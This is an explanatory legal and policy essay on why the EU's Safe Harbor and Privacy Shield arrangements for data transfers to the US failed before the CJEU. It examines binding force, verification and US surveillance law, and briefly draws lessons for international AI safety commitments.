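# Why cross-border data assurances failed, and what that means for international AI safety commitments

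## Who a promise binds and who can check it

An assurance is a statement by a company or government that it will or will not do something, which the recipient cannot independently check. Cross-border data assurances concern personal data (information about an identifiable person, such as an email or a payroll record) sent from a country with strict privacy law to a country with different law. The European Union has relied on them since 2000 to let companies send data to the United States. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), has struck down two of these arrangements, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. American companies had promised to handle the data properly, but the court was mainly concerned about what US law allowed US intelligence agencies to do with it.

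### Why the EU restricts exports, and how it allows them

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees respect for private life and the protection of personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), sets out the detailed rules. Such rules would achieve little if a company could escape them by moving its records to a server abroad. The legal scholar Murphy (2022) gives this as the reason for restricting data exports in *Assessing the Implications of Schrems II for EU–US Data Flow*. The GDPR lets data leave only on conditions meant to keep its protection intact.

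The easiest route for a company is an adequacy decision. This is a ruling by the European Commission, the EU's executive body, that a country outside the EU protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. The Commission must examine the country's privacy law, courts, regulators and treaties, as well as its national security law and its officials' access to data. The country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's but need not be identical, a test that the CJEU (2020) applied in the Privacy Shield case. *Transfers of Personal Data to Third Countries or International Organisations*, by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists the steps for adoption: the European Commission proposes a decision, a board of European regulators gives an opinion, representatives of the EU countries approve the decision, and the commissioners adopt it. After that, a transfer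 to the country is treated like one inside the EU. According to Murphy, the United States never sought a full adequacy decision, reportedly because it did not expect to get one. It instead negotiated special arrangements for companies that signed up to a set of principles.

Without an adequacy decision, most exporters use standard contractual clauses, which are Commission-approved terms under which a data exporter and a foreign recipient promise to protect the data. The GDPR also accepts binding rules within a corporate group, and it has exceptions for particular cases, such as when a person has explicitly agreed to a transfer after being warned of the risks.

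The two main routes differ in who must examine the foreign country's law. Before an adequacy decision, the Commission must examine that law, including the law on surveillance. The standard clauses are the same for every destination, and the Commission can approve them without examining any particular country. The exporter must then assess, case by case, whether the law in the recipient's country allows the recipient to comply with the clauses.

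Each EU country also has a data protection authority, which investigates complaints and can halt transfers. An adequacy decision binds every EU country until the CJEU declares it invalid, so an authority that doubts the decision cannot ignore it. The authority must still examine complaints independently, and if it shares the complainant's doubts, it must go to a national court, which can refer the question to the CJEU. Where no adequacy decision applies, the authority has more power. It must stop a transfer if the recipient cannot honour the contractual clauses, nothing else protects the data and the exporter has not stopped the transfer itself.

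### Four kinds of promise

Companies and governments have offered very different things as protection. The table sorts them by legal form and shows the usual position, which particular laws can change.

| Promise | Whom it binds | Who can withdraw it | Who can sue over a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's public pledge | The company | The company | Usually a consumer regulator, on the ground that the company misled people |
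| A contract between two companies | Those two companies | The companies, on the contract's terms | Either company, and anyone to whom the contract gives rights |
| A letter or order from a government's executive | A letter may bind nobody; an order binds the agencies under the executive | The same executive or its successor | Usually nobody outside the government |
| A treaty or statute | A treaty binds the states that join it; a statute binds whomever it covers, agencies included | A state can leave a treaty on its terms; a legislature can repeal a statute | Other states, where a tribunal has jurisdiction; people to whom domestic law gives a claim |

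A public pledge can bind the company that makes it. American firms that joined Privacy Shield made commitments that the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection regulator, could enforce. *New challenges to transfers of personal data*, an analysis that the Brussels think tank Bruegel published after the 2020 judgment, calls these commercial arrangements unproblematic and largely irrelevant to the court's two rulings, which were about government surveillance.

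Contracts go a little further, because people who did not sign them can sometimes enforce them. The current standard clauses, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/914* (2021), let people whose data is transferred sue either company, in the EU country where they live, over most of the promises. The foreign recipient accepts the authority of that country's courts in advance, and agrees to answer a European regulator's questions and submit to audits.

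A letter from a government's executive may contain no promise at all, even though it seems to carry more weight because the executive runs the intelligence agencies. Bruegel read the US letters behind Privacy Shield as describing what the agencies were already doing, with no commitment for the future. A presidential order is firmer because the agencies have to obey it. In 2016, the Commission was reassured by a presidential directive that, by its account, bound the whole US intelligence community and would remain in force after a change of administration, but any president could replace it.

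Statutes are harder to undo, but it matters whom they protect. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the US law under which the government compelled American communications companies to help collect foreigners' communications. It set firm limits on the agencies, including a ban on intentionally targeting Americans abroad (U.S. Code, 2023). German and Irish citizens outside the United States had no such protection, because they were among the people the law allowed the agencies to target. The law therefore bound the right actor, the US agencies, but its ban on targeting protected Americans rather than Europeans.

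Of the four, only a treaty puts the foreign government itself under a legal duty to another government. For this reason, under the GDPR, a foreign court's or agency's order to hand over data has force in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty between the two countries, unless the transfer has another lawful basis in the GDPR.

### A Dublin firm, a California firm and a US agency

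Suppose a travel company in Dublin stores its customers' records and emails with a hosting company in California, and the two firms sign the standard contractual clauses. Both firms warrant that they have no reason to think US law will stop the California firm from complying with the contract. They must write down how they reached that view and show it to the regulator on request.

A US intelligence agency then takes an interest in one of the customers, an Irish citizen living in Dublin. Under Section 702 it does not need a court order naming her. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification, which sets out the kinds of intelligence they want and the procedures they will follow. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which mostly works in secret, can approve the certification for up to a year. The government then sends the California firm a directive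 requiring it to help collect the communications of the people the agency selects.

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but the example still holds in December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that directives already in force remain binding until they expire, and that the court reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March. The intelligence chiefs have since asked Congress to restore the law. On 18 November it was still undecided whether the annual defence bill would include it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a court order for each target once the current approval runs out.

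The California firm's contract gives it no reason to refuse the demand. The clauses require the firm to review whether the demand is lawful, to challenge it if there are reasonable grounds to think it is not, and to disclose as little as the law permits. But the firm has to judge the demand largely by American law. If that law authorises the directive, a challenge will probably fail, and the contract allows for the firm to disclose the data once procedural rules require it.

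The firm also cannot use its promise to Dublin as a defense in the American court, because the agency never signed the contract. In 2020 the CJEU treated it as common ground between the parties that the clauses cannot bind the foreign country's authorities, who are not a party to them. The US government can ask the surveillance court to enforce the directive, and the court can hold a disobedient firm in contempt. The Brennan Center, an American legal policy institute, puts the fines at $250,000 a day or more. A firm that complies is protected by statute from liability in the United States, and that protection also continues after the law lapses. Some lawmakers worried in June that companies would use the lapse to resist, but McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reported that advocates on all sides thought such challenges would probably fail. There is a precedent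 from 2008, when the surveillance court decided that a directive under an expired predecessor law still had effect and that the court could still hear the government's request to enforce it.

The contract has consequences only for the two firms. The California firm must tell the Dublin firm that it can no longer keep its promises. The Dublin firm must then suspend the transfers unless some further safeguard solves the problem, and it may end the contract. The customer can seek compensation from either firm in an Irish court if a breach of her rights has harmed her. None of this retrieves an email the agency already has, and she cannot use the contract to sue the agency.

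The clauses are still useful. The court upheld them in 2020, partly because they oblige the firms to stop transferring data when they cannot comply. In a country whose government leaves the data alone, a contract between the companies may be enough protection. It is not enough where the local authorities have a legal power to interfere, because the contract does not bind them.

### Two ways a promise can fail

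The first way a promise can fail is that it does not bind the actor who could break it. The California firm has just run into this problem, since its government can override its promise even if the firm is entirely sincere.

The second way is that nobody on the receiving end can see a breach. The California firm has promised to tell Dublin about a government demand, but US law may forbid it. The clauses then require only that the firm use its best efforts to get the ban lifted and give a more general notice that it can no longer comply. The firm also can't report what it doesn't know, and it might not know about data intercepted on the way to it. The Irish High Court, whose findings the CJEU set out in its judgment, found that a separate presidential order, Executive Order 12333, allowed the National Security Agency to collect data from cables on the Atlantic seabed before the data arrived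 in the United States.

The missing element is verification, a process that lets one party establish from evidence it can trust whether another is keeping a rule. The standard clauses provide some verification, since a European regulator can demand the California firm's documents and audit the firm to learn something about how it stores or shares data. But the regulator has no equivalent right to inspect the intelligence agency. Corporate groups that move data under their own binding rules must also arrange audits and give regulators the results on request. How far this counts as verification depends on who carries out the audit and whether the regulator can test what the group hands over.

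Either failure can occur without the other. A statute can fully bind an agency while outsiders cannot tell whether the agency obeys it. The surveillance court's reported approval of March 2026 has legal force, yet two leading senators had to press the government to publish it, and the Congressional Research Service could find no published version by 22 June. Conversely, if a president openly revokes an order that protected foreigners' data, every foreign government can see it, but possibly none has a legal way to prevent it. More inspection would not help in that case, and a stronger law does little for someone who can never find out that an official broke it.

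Companies and governments have also promised to test powerful AI systems and to hold back dangerous ones. A government with authority over an AI company could override that company's pledge, much as the agency overrides the contract with Dublin. The work happens inside data centres that outsiders cannot freely enter, so the people relying on the promise may never learn that someone has broken it.

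## Safe Harbor, 2000 to 2015

Safe Harbor, the first of the two arrangements the CJEU struck down, failed in two ways. It placed no duty on US intelligence agencies, and nobody routinely checked whether participating companies kept their promises.

Safe Harbor's legal basis was the Data Protection Directive of 1995, the GDPR's predecessor, which already allowed data exports only to countries with an "adequate" level of protection. The United States regulated privacy sector by sector and left much of the rest to industry. The US Commerce Department therefore wrote principles that individual companies could adopt. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 26 July 2000* (2000) treated American companies that adopted and followed those principles as protecting European data adequately.

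### How a company joined

Safe Harbor had seven principles. A company had to tell people why it was collecting their data, and let them opt out before it gave the data to third parties or used it for an incompatible purpose. It could pass data to subcontractors only under certain conditions. It also had to keep the data secure and relevant to its purpose, let people see and correct it, and give them somewhere to take a complaint.

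A company joined by sending the Commerce Department a letter signed by one of its officers. In the letter, the company described what it did with European data, where the public could read its privacy policy, how it verified its own compliance (in-house checks were acceptable) and who would hear complaints. It received the benefits of membership from the day it certified itself, and had to recertify each year. The department kept a public list of members.

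The company also had to declare publicly that it followed the principles, because this gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) grounds to treat a breach as deception. The European Commission's *The implementation of Commission Decision 520/2000/EC* (2004) pointed out that if a company never published this promise, the FTC had nothing to enforce. Banks and telecoms companies could not join because the FTC had no authority over them.

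US law took precedence over the principles. Companies could depart from them "to the extent necessary to meet national security", law enforcement or public interest needs. They could also depart from them where a statute, regulation or court ruling created a conflicting obligation or explicitly authorised the departure. A company relying on this second exception had to be able to show that it had departed no further than necessary. The decision put no comparable duty on agencies seeking the data.

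European regulators had little power over a member company they distrusted. They could suspend transfers to it if a US enforcement body or the company's complaints body had found a violation. Otherwise they needed grounds to think that a violation was substantially likely, that the enforcers would not deal with it in time, and that people faced an imminent risk of grave harm. By 2013 the Commission knew of no regulator that had suspended a transfer under these rules.

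### What the reviews found

The early reviews mostly compared what companies had published with what the principles required. The World Privacy Forum's *Commerce and International Privacy Activities* quotes the first review, a 2001 study for the Commission, which found shortcomings in "virtually every single adherent" and an "abysmal level of implementation". Few companies had joined by then, so these could have been early problems that would pass.

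In November 2003 the Safe Harbor list had 401 companies, and academics working for the European Commission read the privacy policies of a random tenth of them. Relatively few policies reflected all seven principles, and some companies had no visible statement that they followed the principles. The academics thought confusion was a more likely cause than bad faith. They also noted that the Commerce Department spent one business day reviewing each certification.

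Nobody audited companies for the 2004 review. The European Commission said that audits were expensive and that it had no power to impose them. It suggested that the absence of complaints might be some indication of compliance. That is weak evidence, because people can't complain about misuse of their data if they never learn of it. The panel of European regulators set up to hear complaints had received none, and the Commission itself suspected that people did not know the panel existed.

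Connolly (2008), a consultant at the Australian firm Galexia, made the first check of the whole list in *The US Safe Harbor*. He examined all 1,597 entries and found only 1,109 current members, of which 348 met what he considered the basic requirements. Another 206 organisations falsely claimed on their websites to be members. His test was strict in places. He excluded 107 companies because their chosen dispute body was too expensive, and 151 because people needed a password or had to ask to see the privacy policy. Counting both groups as compliant would raise the total to at most about 600, little more than half of the current members, and he tested only one of the seven principles.

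Safe Harbor had 3,246 current members by September 2013. The European Commission's *The Functioning of the Safe Harbour from the Perspective of EU Citizens* (2013) reported that about 10% of companies claiming membership were not on the current list. By one estimate, over 30% of members gave no information about dispute resolution in their online policies. The Commerce Department had removed 323 companies from the list by the end of 2011, mostly because they had closed, merged or asked to leave. None seemed to have been removed because the department found a compliance problem.

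The FTC had promised to prioritize complaints referred by European authorities, but received none in the first ten years. It then began looking for Safe Harbor violations in all its privacy investigations, and brought ten cases between 2009 and 2012. Most of the cases were against companies that had let their certification lapse while still claiming to be members, though the FTC also acted against Google, Facebook and Myspace. In January 2014 it announced settlements with twelve more companies, including National Football League teams, over false claims, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Targets Multiple Industries in International Safe Harbor Enforcement Actions* (2014).

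The programme improved somewhat. The Commerce Department turned away 12% of first-time applicants in 2013, up from 6% in 2010, and over 90% of members now had a public privacy policy. The Future of Privacy Forum (2013), an American think tank, defended the programme with case studies of the work that Intel, Procter & Gamble and others had put into complying. Some companies evidently took it seriously. But the Commerce Department was still reviewing companies' policies without fully examining what they did in practice, so a well-drafted policy could pass regardless of how the company handled the data.

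### What the Snowden leak revealed

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, leaked documents about surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). The R Street Institute's *The Rise and Fall of the Safe Harbor Privacy Treaty* describes the two programmes that mattered most for Safe Harbor. Under PRISM, the NSA obtained private data such as emails and messages from large online services. Under Upstream, it copied data travelling across the internet's infrastructure, with help it could compel from telecoms companies. Both programmes ran under Section 702.

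The Commission found that every company involved in PRISM appeared to be a member of Safe Harbor. The scheme had therefore become one of the "conduits" through which US intelligence reached data from Europe. In a joint working group with the United States, the Commission learned that the safeguards in US law mostly covered American citizens and residents. Neither Europeans nor Americans could see, correct or delete the data the US programmes collected about them, or seek redress from a court or an official body.

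Safe Harbor's published text had included an exception for national security since 2000, so any careful reader could have seen that the scheme did not restrain the agencies. But outsiders could not tell how much data the agencies were taking, and the Commission said in 2013 that access on such a scale had not been foreseeable when it approved the scheme. Connolly (2013), in *EU/US Safe Harbor*, told the European Parliament that only 1–2% of members' privacy policies mentioned the exception.

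The compliance reviews had uncovered none of this because they examined companies' policies and complaint procedures, not the NSA's activities. *Institutionalizing personal data protection in times of institutional distrust* (2016) attributes the court case that followed to Snowden and the Austrian privacy campaigner Maximilian Schrems. The Commission began its own review of Safe Harbor only after the leak. In November 2013 it concluded that Safe Harbor could not continue as it was, but that revoking it would harm the companies using it, so it opened talks with Washington and left the decision in force.

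### A complaint about Facebook

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), usually called Schrems I, began with a complaint in June 2013. Schrems, a Facebook user since 2008, had a contract with Facebook Ireland, as did every user in the EU. Facebook Ireland sent some or all of its users' data to its parent company's servers in the United States. Schrems asked the Irish Data Protection Commissioner to forbid the transfer of his data, arguing that US law and practice did not protect it from surveillance.

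The commissioner refused to investigate. He said there was no evidence that the NSA had looked at Schrems's own data, and that in any case the European Commission had decided in 2000 that the United States protected data adequately.

Schrems challenged the refusal in the Irish High Court. The judge accepted that US surveillance served necessary aims, but thought Snowden had shown a "significant over-reach" by the NSA and other agencies. EU citizens had no effective right to be heard, because oversight took place in secret and without them. Under Irish law alone, the commissioner should have investigated. But EU Law Radar's *Case C-362/14, Schrems* explains that Schrems would lose if EU law prevented the commissioner from questioning the Commission's finding. In July 2014 the High Court asked the CJEU whether the commissioner was "absolutely bound" by that finding.

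### What the court decided

On 6 October 2015, the CJEU first answered the Irish question by establishing the present rule that national authorities must examine complaints even about a country the Commission has approved. Safe Harbor's limits on those authorities were unlawful because the Commission had no power to stop them from examining whether its own finding was compatible with people's fundamental rights.

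The Court of Justice of the European Union then went further than the High Court had asked and examined whether the Safe Harbor decision was valid. The directive did not define "adequate", so the court interpreted it to mean protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. It relied on the directive's wording, which required that the foreign country "ensures" protection through its domestic law or international commitments, and reasoned that a lower standard would defeat the purpose of restricting data exports. A country may use different means from the EU's, but they must work in practice. The Commission also had to recheck its finding periodically, and the court would review that finding strictly.

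The court said self-certification could, in principle, be part of an adequate system, but that its reliability depended on "effective detection and supervision mechanisms" that could identify and punish violations in practice. After thirteen years of poor compliance figures, the judges could have based their ruling on the lack of such mechanisms, but they didn't, and said they had no need to examine the content of the Safe Harbor principles.

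They were more concerned with who had to follow the principles. The principles applied only to companies that had certified themselves, not to US public authorities. When national security or another overriding US requirement conflicted with the principles, the companies were "bound to disregard those principles without limitation". The Commission's decision contained no finding that US rules limited what the authorities could then do with Europeans' data.

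The Safe Harbor decision contained nothing about an effective remedy against government surveillance either. The FTC handled commercial disputes and the private dispute bodies handled companies' compliance with the principles, so neither could rule on whether government surveillance was lawful. The court added that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications would compromise the essence of the right to privacy. It also said that a law giving people no legal means to see, correct or erase data about themselves would fail to respect the essence of the right to judicial protection.

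The court invalidated the decision because the Commission had not made a required finding. Before approving a country, the Commission had to find, and give reasons for finding, that the country's law or international commitments in fact ensured essentially equivalent protection. In 2000 it had made no such finding about the United States. The court made no finding of its own about what US agencies were doing, so these remarks were not a verdict on American surveillance. R Street goes further than the judgment when it reports that the ruling rested on US methods going beyond what EU privacy law allows.

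The court also removed an obstacle for people who suspect secret surveillance. It ruled that a person can establish an interference with their privacy without showing that it harmed them. The Irish commissioner had counted it against Schrems that he had no evidence the NSA had accessed his data, but hardly anyone could have produced such evidence about a secret programme.

### Did the court know enough?

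Brookings' *The oracle at Luxembourg* criticises how the court reached its 2015 judgment. It describes the judgment as close to a hypothetical opinion, resting on allegations from news stories that no party contradicted. The complaint about the parties is fair, because neither Facebook nor the US government took part in the case, so nobody defended American law or explained how the programmes worked.

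The court ruled on a narrow ground, which answers much of this criticism. The judges had to decide what the Commission had established in 2000, and they could do that by reading its decision. Brookings itself acknowledges that the court faulted the Commission for failing to investigate, and did not find that US law was as sweeping as the laws the court described. The court also had more evidence than news stories. It cited the Commission's own 2013 findings on surveillance and the lack of redress, which drew on the working group that included US officials. As Murphy notes, the Irish High Court had observed that the accuracy of much of what Snowden revealed did not seem to be in dispute.

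The criticism applies more strongly to the court's remarks about laws that allow general access to communications. The judges never established that US law allowed such access, but their remarks encouraged readers to assume that it did. The court did not have a full enough record to condemn a foreign surveillance system.

The Future of Privacy Forum had made a different objection two years earlier. It argued that Safe Harbor was never designed to restrict national security collection, so it made no sense to judge it on that basis. This is correct about the scheme's purpose, but it does not help the Commission. The directive required the country to ensure adequate protection, and a scheme that covered only the conduct of companies could not show that it did. The ruling left the Commission free to approve a new arrangement if it could show that US law limited surveillance and gave Europeans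 a remedy.

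## Privacy Shield, 2016 to 2020

The European Commission approved Safe Harbor's successor, Privacy Shield, on 12 July 2016. American companies still certified themselves against a set of principles. Privacy Shield added letters from the US government describing the limits on its intelligence agencies, an Ombudsperson to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance, and a yearly joint review.

The rules for companies became stricter too. In the International Trade Administration's *Privacy Shield Framework* (2016), which contains the American side of the package, the Commerce Department promised to check each company's privacy policy before listing it, search for false claims of membership and double the staff running the scheme. It would also send members detailed questionnaires, which went further than reading their published policies but still relied on the companies' answers. A person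 whose complaint remained unresolved could take the company to arbitration. These changes addressed much of what reviewers had criticised since 2001, but they had no effect on surveillance. The chairwoman of the FTC noted in her letter that the agency had no jurisdiction over national security.

### What US officials offered

Robert Litt, the top lawyer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, wrote two letters about surveillance to officials at the US Commerce Department. The department sent them to Brussels with the rest of the package. The first summarised what the United States had told the Commission during two and a half years of talks. Litt wrote that the agencies did not engage in "indiscriminate surveillance of anyone, including ordinary European citizens". They had targeted about 90,000 people under Section 702 in 2014,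 out of more than three billion internet users. One large company, with at least 400 million subscribers, had reported that national security requests affected fewer than 20,000 accounts.

The figures are good evidence that the agencies were not using Section 702 to read everybody's email. But the first figure leaves out the people who wrote to targets, and the second leaves out any data that agencies took from cables without asking the company. Litt would neither confirm nor deny press reports of tapping on the transatlantic cables. He wrote that if the agencies did collect data there, they would follow the limits he had described.

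Litt's second letter, from June 2016, dealt with bulk collection, which means gathering a large volume of communications without using an identifier such as a target's email address. He gave the example of a terrorist group in one region of a Middle Eastern country plotting attacks in Europe. If the agencies did not know the members' names or phone numbers, they might collect communications to and from the whole region and search them afterwards. Litt accepted the word "bulk" but rejected "mass" and "indiscriminate" because the agencies would filter what they collected.

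In a separate letter, Secretary of State John Kerry promised to create the Ombudsperson. The attached memorandum, *EU-U.S. Privacy Shield Ombudsperson mechanism regarding signals intelligence*, gave the job to the State Department official who already heard foreign governments' concerns about surveillance, at that time Under Secretary Catherine Novelli. If a European alleged a violation, the Ombudsperson would refer it to a body with the power to investigate, such as an agency's inspector general. Inspectors general are independent by statute and can see classified files, but can only recommend changes. The US government promised that agencies would correct any breach found, so that the Ombudsperson could tell the complainant it had been corrected. If the work outgrew the available resources, the United States would discuss "adjustments" with the Commission.

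In its press release, the European Commission (2016) said the annual review would monitor the whole arrangement, including the promises about surveillance. US intelligence experts and European regulators would take part, and the Commission would publish a report. Litt described the review more modestly, as an opportunity to discuss questions, and wrote that the Commerce Department "may, in its discretion" invite intelligence officials. The Commission gained a regular meeting where it could ask about surveillance, but no right to inspect an agency's records.

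### The surveillance rules behind the letters

Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, and it was in force throughout Privacy Shield's life. It let intelligence agencies collect foreign intelligence by targeting non-Americans whom they reasonably believed to be outside the United States, even if the targets were not suspected terrorists or spies. An older part of the Act requires the government to show probable cause that a target is a foreign power or its agent and, except in emergencies, to get a court order first. Section 702 did not require probable cause or a court order for individual targets.

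Each year, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the programme as a whole, including the agencies' procedures for choosing targets and handling what they collected. Intelligence staff then picked the "selectors", such as email addresses or phone numbers, and recorded their reasons. The Justice Department later reviewed the record for every selector.

Under a PRISM directive, an internet company had to hand over all communications to and from a selector. Under Upstream, the NSA filtered traffic from telecoms companies' networks for communications connected to a selector, so the data of people who were not targets also passed through its filters.

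President Reagan issued Executive Order 12333 in 1981, and US intelligence agencies relied on it for collection outside Section 702, including any tapping of the Atlantic cables. The Irish High Court found that no statute governed these activities and no court oversaw them. The order defines foreign intelligence to include information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of "foreign persons", which, read literally, could cover almost anyone abroad.

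President Obama added limits in January 2014, about seven months after the Snowden leak, in Presidential Policy Directive 28, the *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014). The directive stated that everyone has legitimate privacy interests, whatever their nationality, and required surveillance to be "as tailored as feasible". The agencies could use data they had collected in bulk only against espionage, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, cyber threats, threats to US or allied forces, and certain transnational crimes. They could keep a foreigner's data only on the terms that applied to comparable data about an American, and they generally had to delete data they had not assessed within five years.

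For foreigners this was an improvement, because earlier US safeguards had mostly covered Americans. It also left the agencies wide discretion. The list of six purposes restricted how they used bulk data but not how much they collected, and it did not apply to bulk data they held temporarily to find a target. Officials were to review the list every year and could recommend that the president add to it.

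### Promises from the executive

After Snowden's disclosures, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which banned the bulk collection of records under several surveillance powers and let the surveillance court appoint outside lawyers to argue for privacy. But the act did not regulate collection under Executive Order 12333 or require a court order for each Section 702 target. In *Schrems II*, the legal scholar Costello (2020) found "little if any change" in the surveillance behind Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield.

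The Commission relied heavily on what American officials told it in letters about the remaining limits. However accurate they were, the letters gave nobody a right to sue. *A paper shield does not protect privacy* (2017), by the British campaign group Privacy International, explains that the group analysed the Commission's draft decision mainly using the letters rather than the US statutes because the draft itself relied mainly on the letters.

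The Commission had a better argument for relying on Directive 28, which bound the agencies because the US Constitution puts the president in charge of foreign intelligence. But Obama had written two reservations into it. The directive did not restrict his own constitutional powers, and it created no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States or its officials.

In October 2022, President Biden revoked much of the directive in a memorandum, *Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28*, because a new executive order had superseded its safeguards. The new order strengthened the protections, but a president could have weakened them the same way, without a vote in Congress.

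### How the case returned to Luxembourg

The 2015 judgment sent Schrems's complaint back to the Irish commissioner. Facebook then said it made most of its transfers under standard contractual clauses, so Schrems rewrote the complaint to challenge those. In May 2016, the commissioner provisionally agreed with him that US law did not give Europeans an adequate remedy and that the clauses could not fix this. She asked the Irish High Court to refer the question of the clauses' validity to the CJEU.

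The Commission approved Privacy Shield six weeks later, while the case was under way. Facebook argued that the Commission's new findings about US law also bound regulators dealing with contracts. The High Court therefore asked what effect Privacy Shield had, and whether the Ombudsperson gave Europeans a proper remedy. The CJEU concluded that it had to examine Privacy Shield itself to give a full answer (paragraphs 160–161).

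The US government took part in this case, in both Dublin and Luxembourg, so critics could not repeat their complaint about the first case that nobody had spoken for the United States. The High Court heard evidence about American law and set out its findings in an October 2017 judgment, which it sent to the CJEU.

### Surveillance beyond what is strictly necessary

On 16 July 2020, in *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd* (case C-311/18), usually called Schrems II, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the same test of essential equivalence as in 2015 (paragraph 162).

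Privacy Shield had kept Safe Harbor's exception for national security, so US security requirements still overrode the principles that companies had agreed to follow (paragraph 164). In 2015 the court had faulted the Commission for making no finding about the limits on US surveillance. For Privacy Shield, the Commission had found that US agencies would interfere with Europeans' rights only as far as strictly necessary, and that Europeans had effective legal protection (paragraph 167). The judges had to decide whether that finding was correct.

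The Court of Justice accepted that governments may limit privacy for good reasons (paragraph 172). But the law that permits an interference must itself define the limits of that interference, with clear and precise rules and minimum safeguards against abuse (paragraphs 175–176). As in 2015, a person did not have to show harm to establish an interference (paragraph 171).

The CJEU relied mainly on the Commission's own finding about Section 702 that the surveillance court approved programmes and checked that they aimed at foreign intelligence, but did not check whether the agencies had properly chosen each target (paragraph 179). The CJEU concluded that Section 702 indicated no limits on the power to run these programmes and no guarantees for the foreigners whom the agencies might target (paragraph 180).

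Taken literally, that conclusion is too strong. Section 702 required a foreign intelligence purpose and court-approved procedures, as Litt had explained to the Commission. The court had a stronger case for requiring the legislation itself to set the limits. Much of the protection for foreigners came from agency procedures and Directive 28, both written by the executive.

The judges next considered whether Directive 28 could make up for the gaps in the statute. When asked, the US government accepted that the directive gave people no rights they could enforce in court against the authorities. The GDPR requires the Commission to take account of whether people have effective and enforceable rights, so the directive was not enough to uphold the Commission's finding (paragraph 181). Order 12333 gave people no enforceable rights either (paragraph 182).

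The court then quoted Litt's second letter, which described when the agencies could collect data in bulk. Under Order 12333, bulk collection gave them access to data on its way to the United States without any review by a judge, and the rules did not set clear and precise limits on it (paragraph 183). The court therefore held that surveillance under Section 702 and the order was not limited to what was strictly necessary (paragraph 184).

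### No court, and an Ombudsperson without power

The EU Charter also guarantees an effective remedy before an independent tribunal. Litt had listed several American statutes under which a foreigner could sue over unlawful surveillance, some for damages. A claimant under the main surveillance statute first had to establish standing, roughly by showing that the surveillance had affected them personally. This is hard to show when the surveillance is secret, and the High Court thought it excessively difficult (paragraph 65). It also found that EU citizens could not rely on the Fourth Amendment, the most important ground for challenging unlawful surveillance in the United States.

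In its 2016 decision, the Commission had already acknowledged that the available legal claims were limited and did not cover surveillance under Order 12333 at all. The judges found this gap enough to rule out equivalent protection (paragraph 191). The Commission had relied on the Ombudsperson to fill it.

The court rejected the Ombudsperson on two grounds. Kerry had called the post independent of the intelligence community, but the Ombudsperson reported directly to him as Secretary of State. The Secretary of State also appointed the Ombudsperson, and nothing in the Commission's decision protected the appointee from dismissal (paragraph 195). The Ombudsperson might therefore be free of pressure from the NSA but still depend on the government the NSA served.

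The court's other ground was that nothing in the decision indicated that the Ombudsperson could issue rulings binding on the intelligence services. The US government had promised that the agencies would correct violations, but the court called this a "political commitment" and found no legal safeguards behind it that a European could rely on (paragraph 196). The Ombudsperson therefore did not offer guarantees equivalent to those of a court (paragraph 197).

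The court declared Privacy Shield invalid and gave companies no grace period. It reasoned that this would not create a legal vacuum, because the GDPR still allowed transfers in particular situations (paragraphs 201–202). The same judgment conditionally upheld the standard contractual clauses, which became the main alternative.

### Could American promises have been enough?

Directive 28 failed because its limits were too loose and the people it was meant to protect could not enforce it. The court did not dispute that the directive bound the intelligence agencies, and the court's own test allows a country to ensure protection through international commitments. A treaty with tighter limits on surveillance and access to an independent tribunal might have passed. People often summarise the case by saying that promises cannot bind a foreign state, which is correct about the companies' promises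 but less so about the government's.

The court struck down Privacy Shield because of what US rules allowed, not because it found that the United States had broken its word. The agreement would have fallen even if every NSA analyst had followed every rule. The rules were public: Congress had openly debated and passed Section 702, and Obama had published a directive that permitted bulk collection. The court used Litt's letter, which he wrote to reassure the Commission, as part of its evidence of how much the rules allowed. Litt had also claimed that nobody had ever wilfully broken the Section 702 rules, and the court made no finding to the contrary.

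More inspection would not have saved Privacy Shield. Even if European inspectors had gone into the NSA and confirmed that it complied fully with Directive 28, the directive would still have allowed it to collect data in bulk, and a European with a grievance would still have had no tribunal to go to.

Europeans had trouble checking what the agencies were doing. Litt would not discuss the cables, and a target of secret surveillance could hardly gather evidence for a lawsuit. But the judges did not need to know how often the agencies used their powers, because the powers themselves failed the test.

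### The American complaint of a double standard

The United States objected that the EU was holding American agencies to a standard that European agencies did not have to meet. The objection has a basis in the EU's treaties, which leave national security to each member state. The CJEU held that this rule concerns only member states, so it did not exempt transfers to the United States from EU law (paragraph 81). The High Court had also asked whether the comparison should include the member states' national security practices. The CJEU answered that the standard was the GDPR read together with the Charter, not national law (paragraphs 100–101). The United States therefore had to meet that standard even if a European government's surveillance was worse than its own.

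Litt had written in 2016 that the role of independent judges in American surveillance of foreigners abroad was "unusual if not unprecedented", and that US intelligence was at least as transparent as any other country's. He was defending his own government, but the court did not refute him, because it never compared the two sides' agencies.

The legal reply is that EU law applies to the European company that exports the data, and adequacy depends on whether the data keeps the protection EU law gives it (paragraphs 92–93), not on which government behaves better. If a French agency breaks the rules, that may be a reason to take France to court, but it does not give Europeans any rights in American courts.

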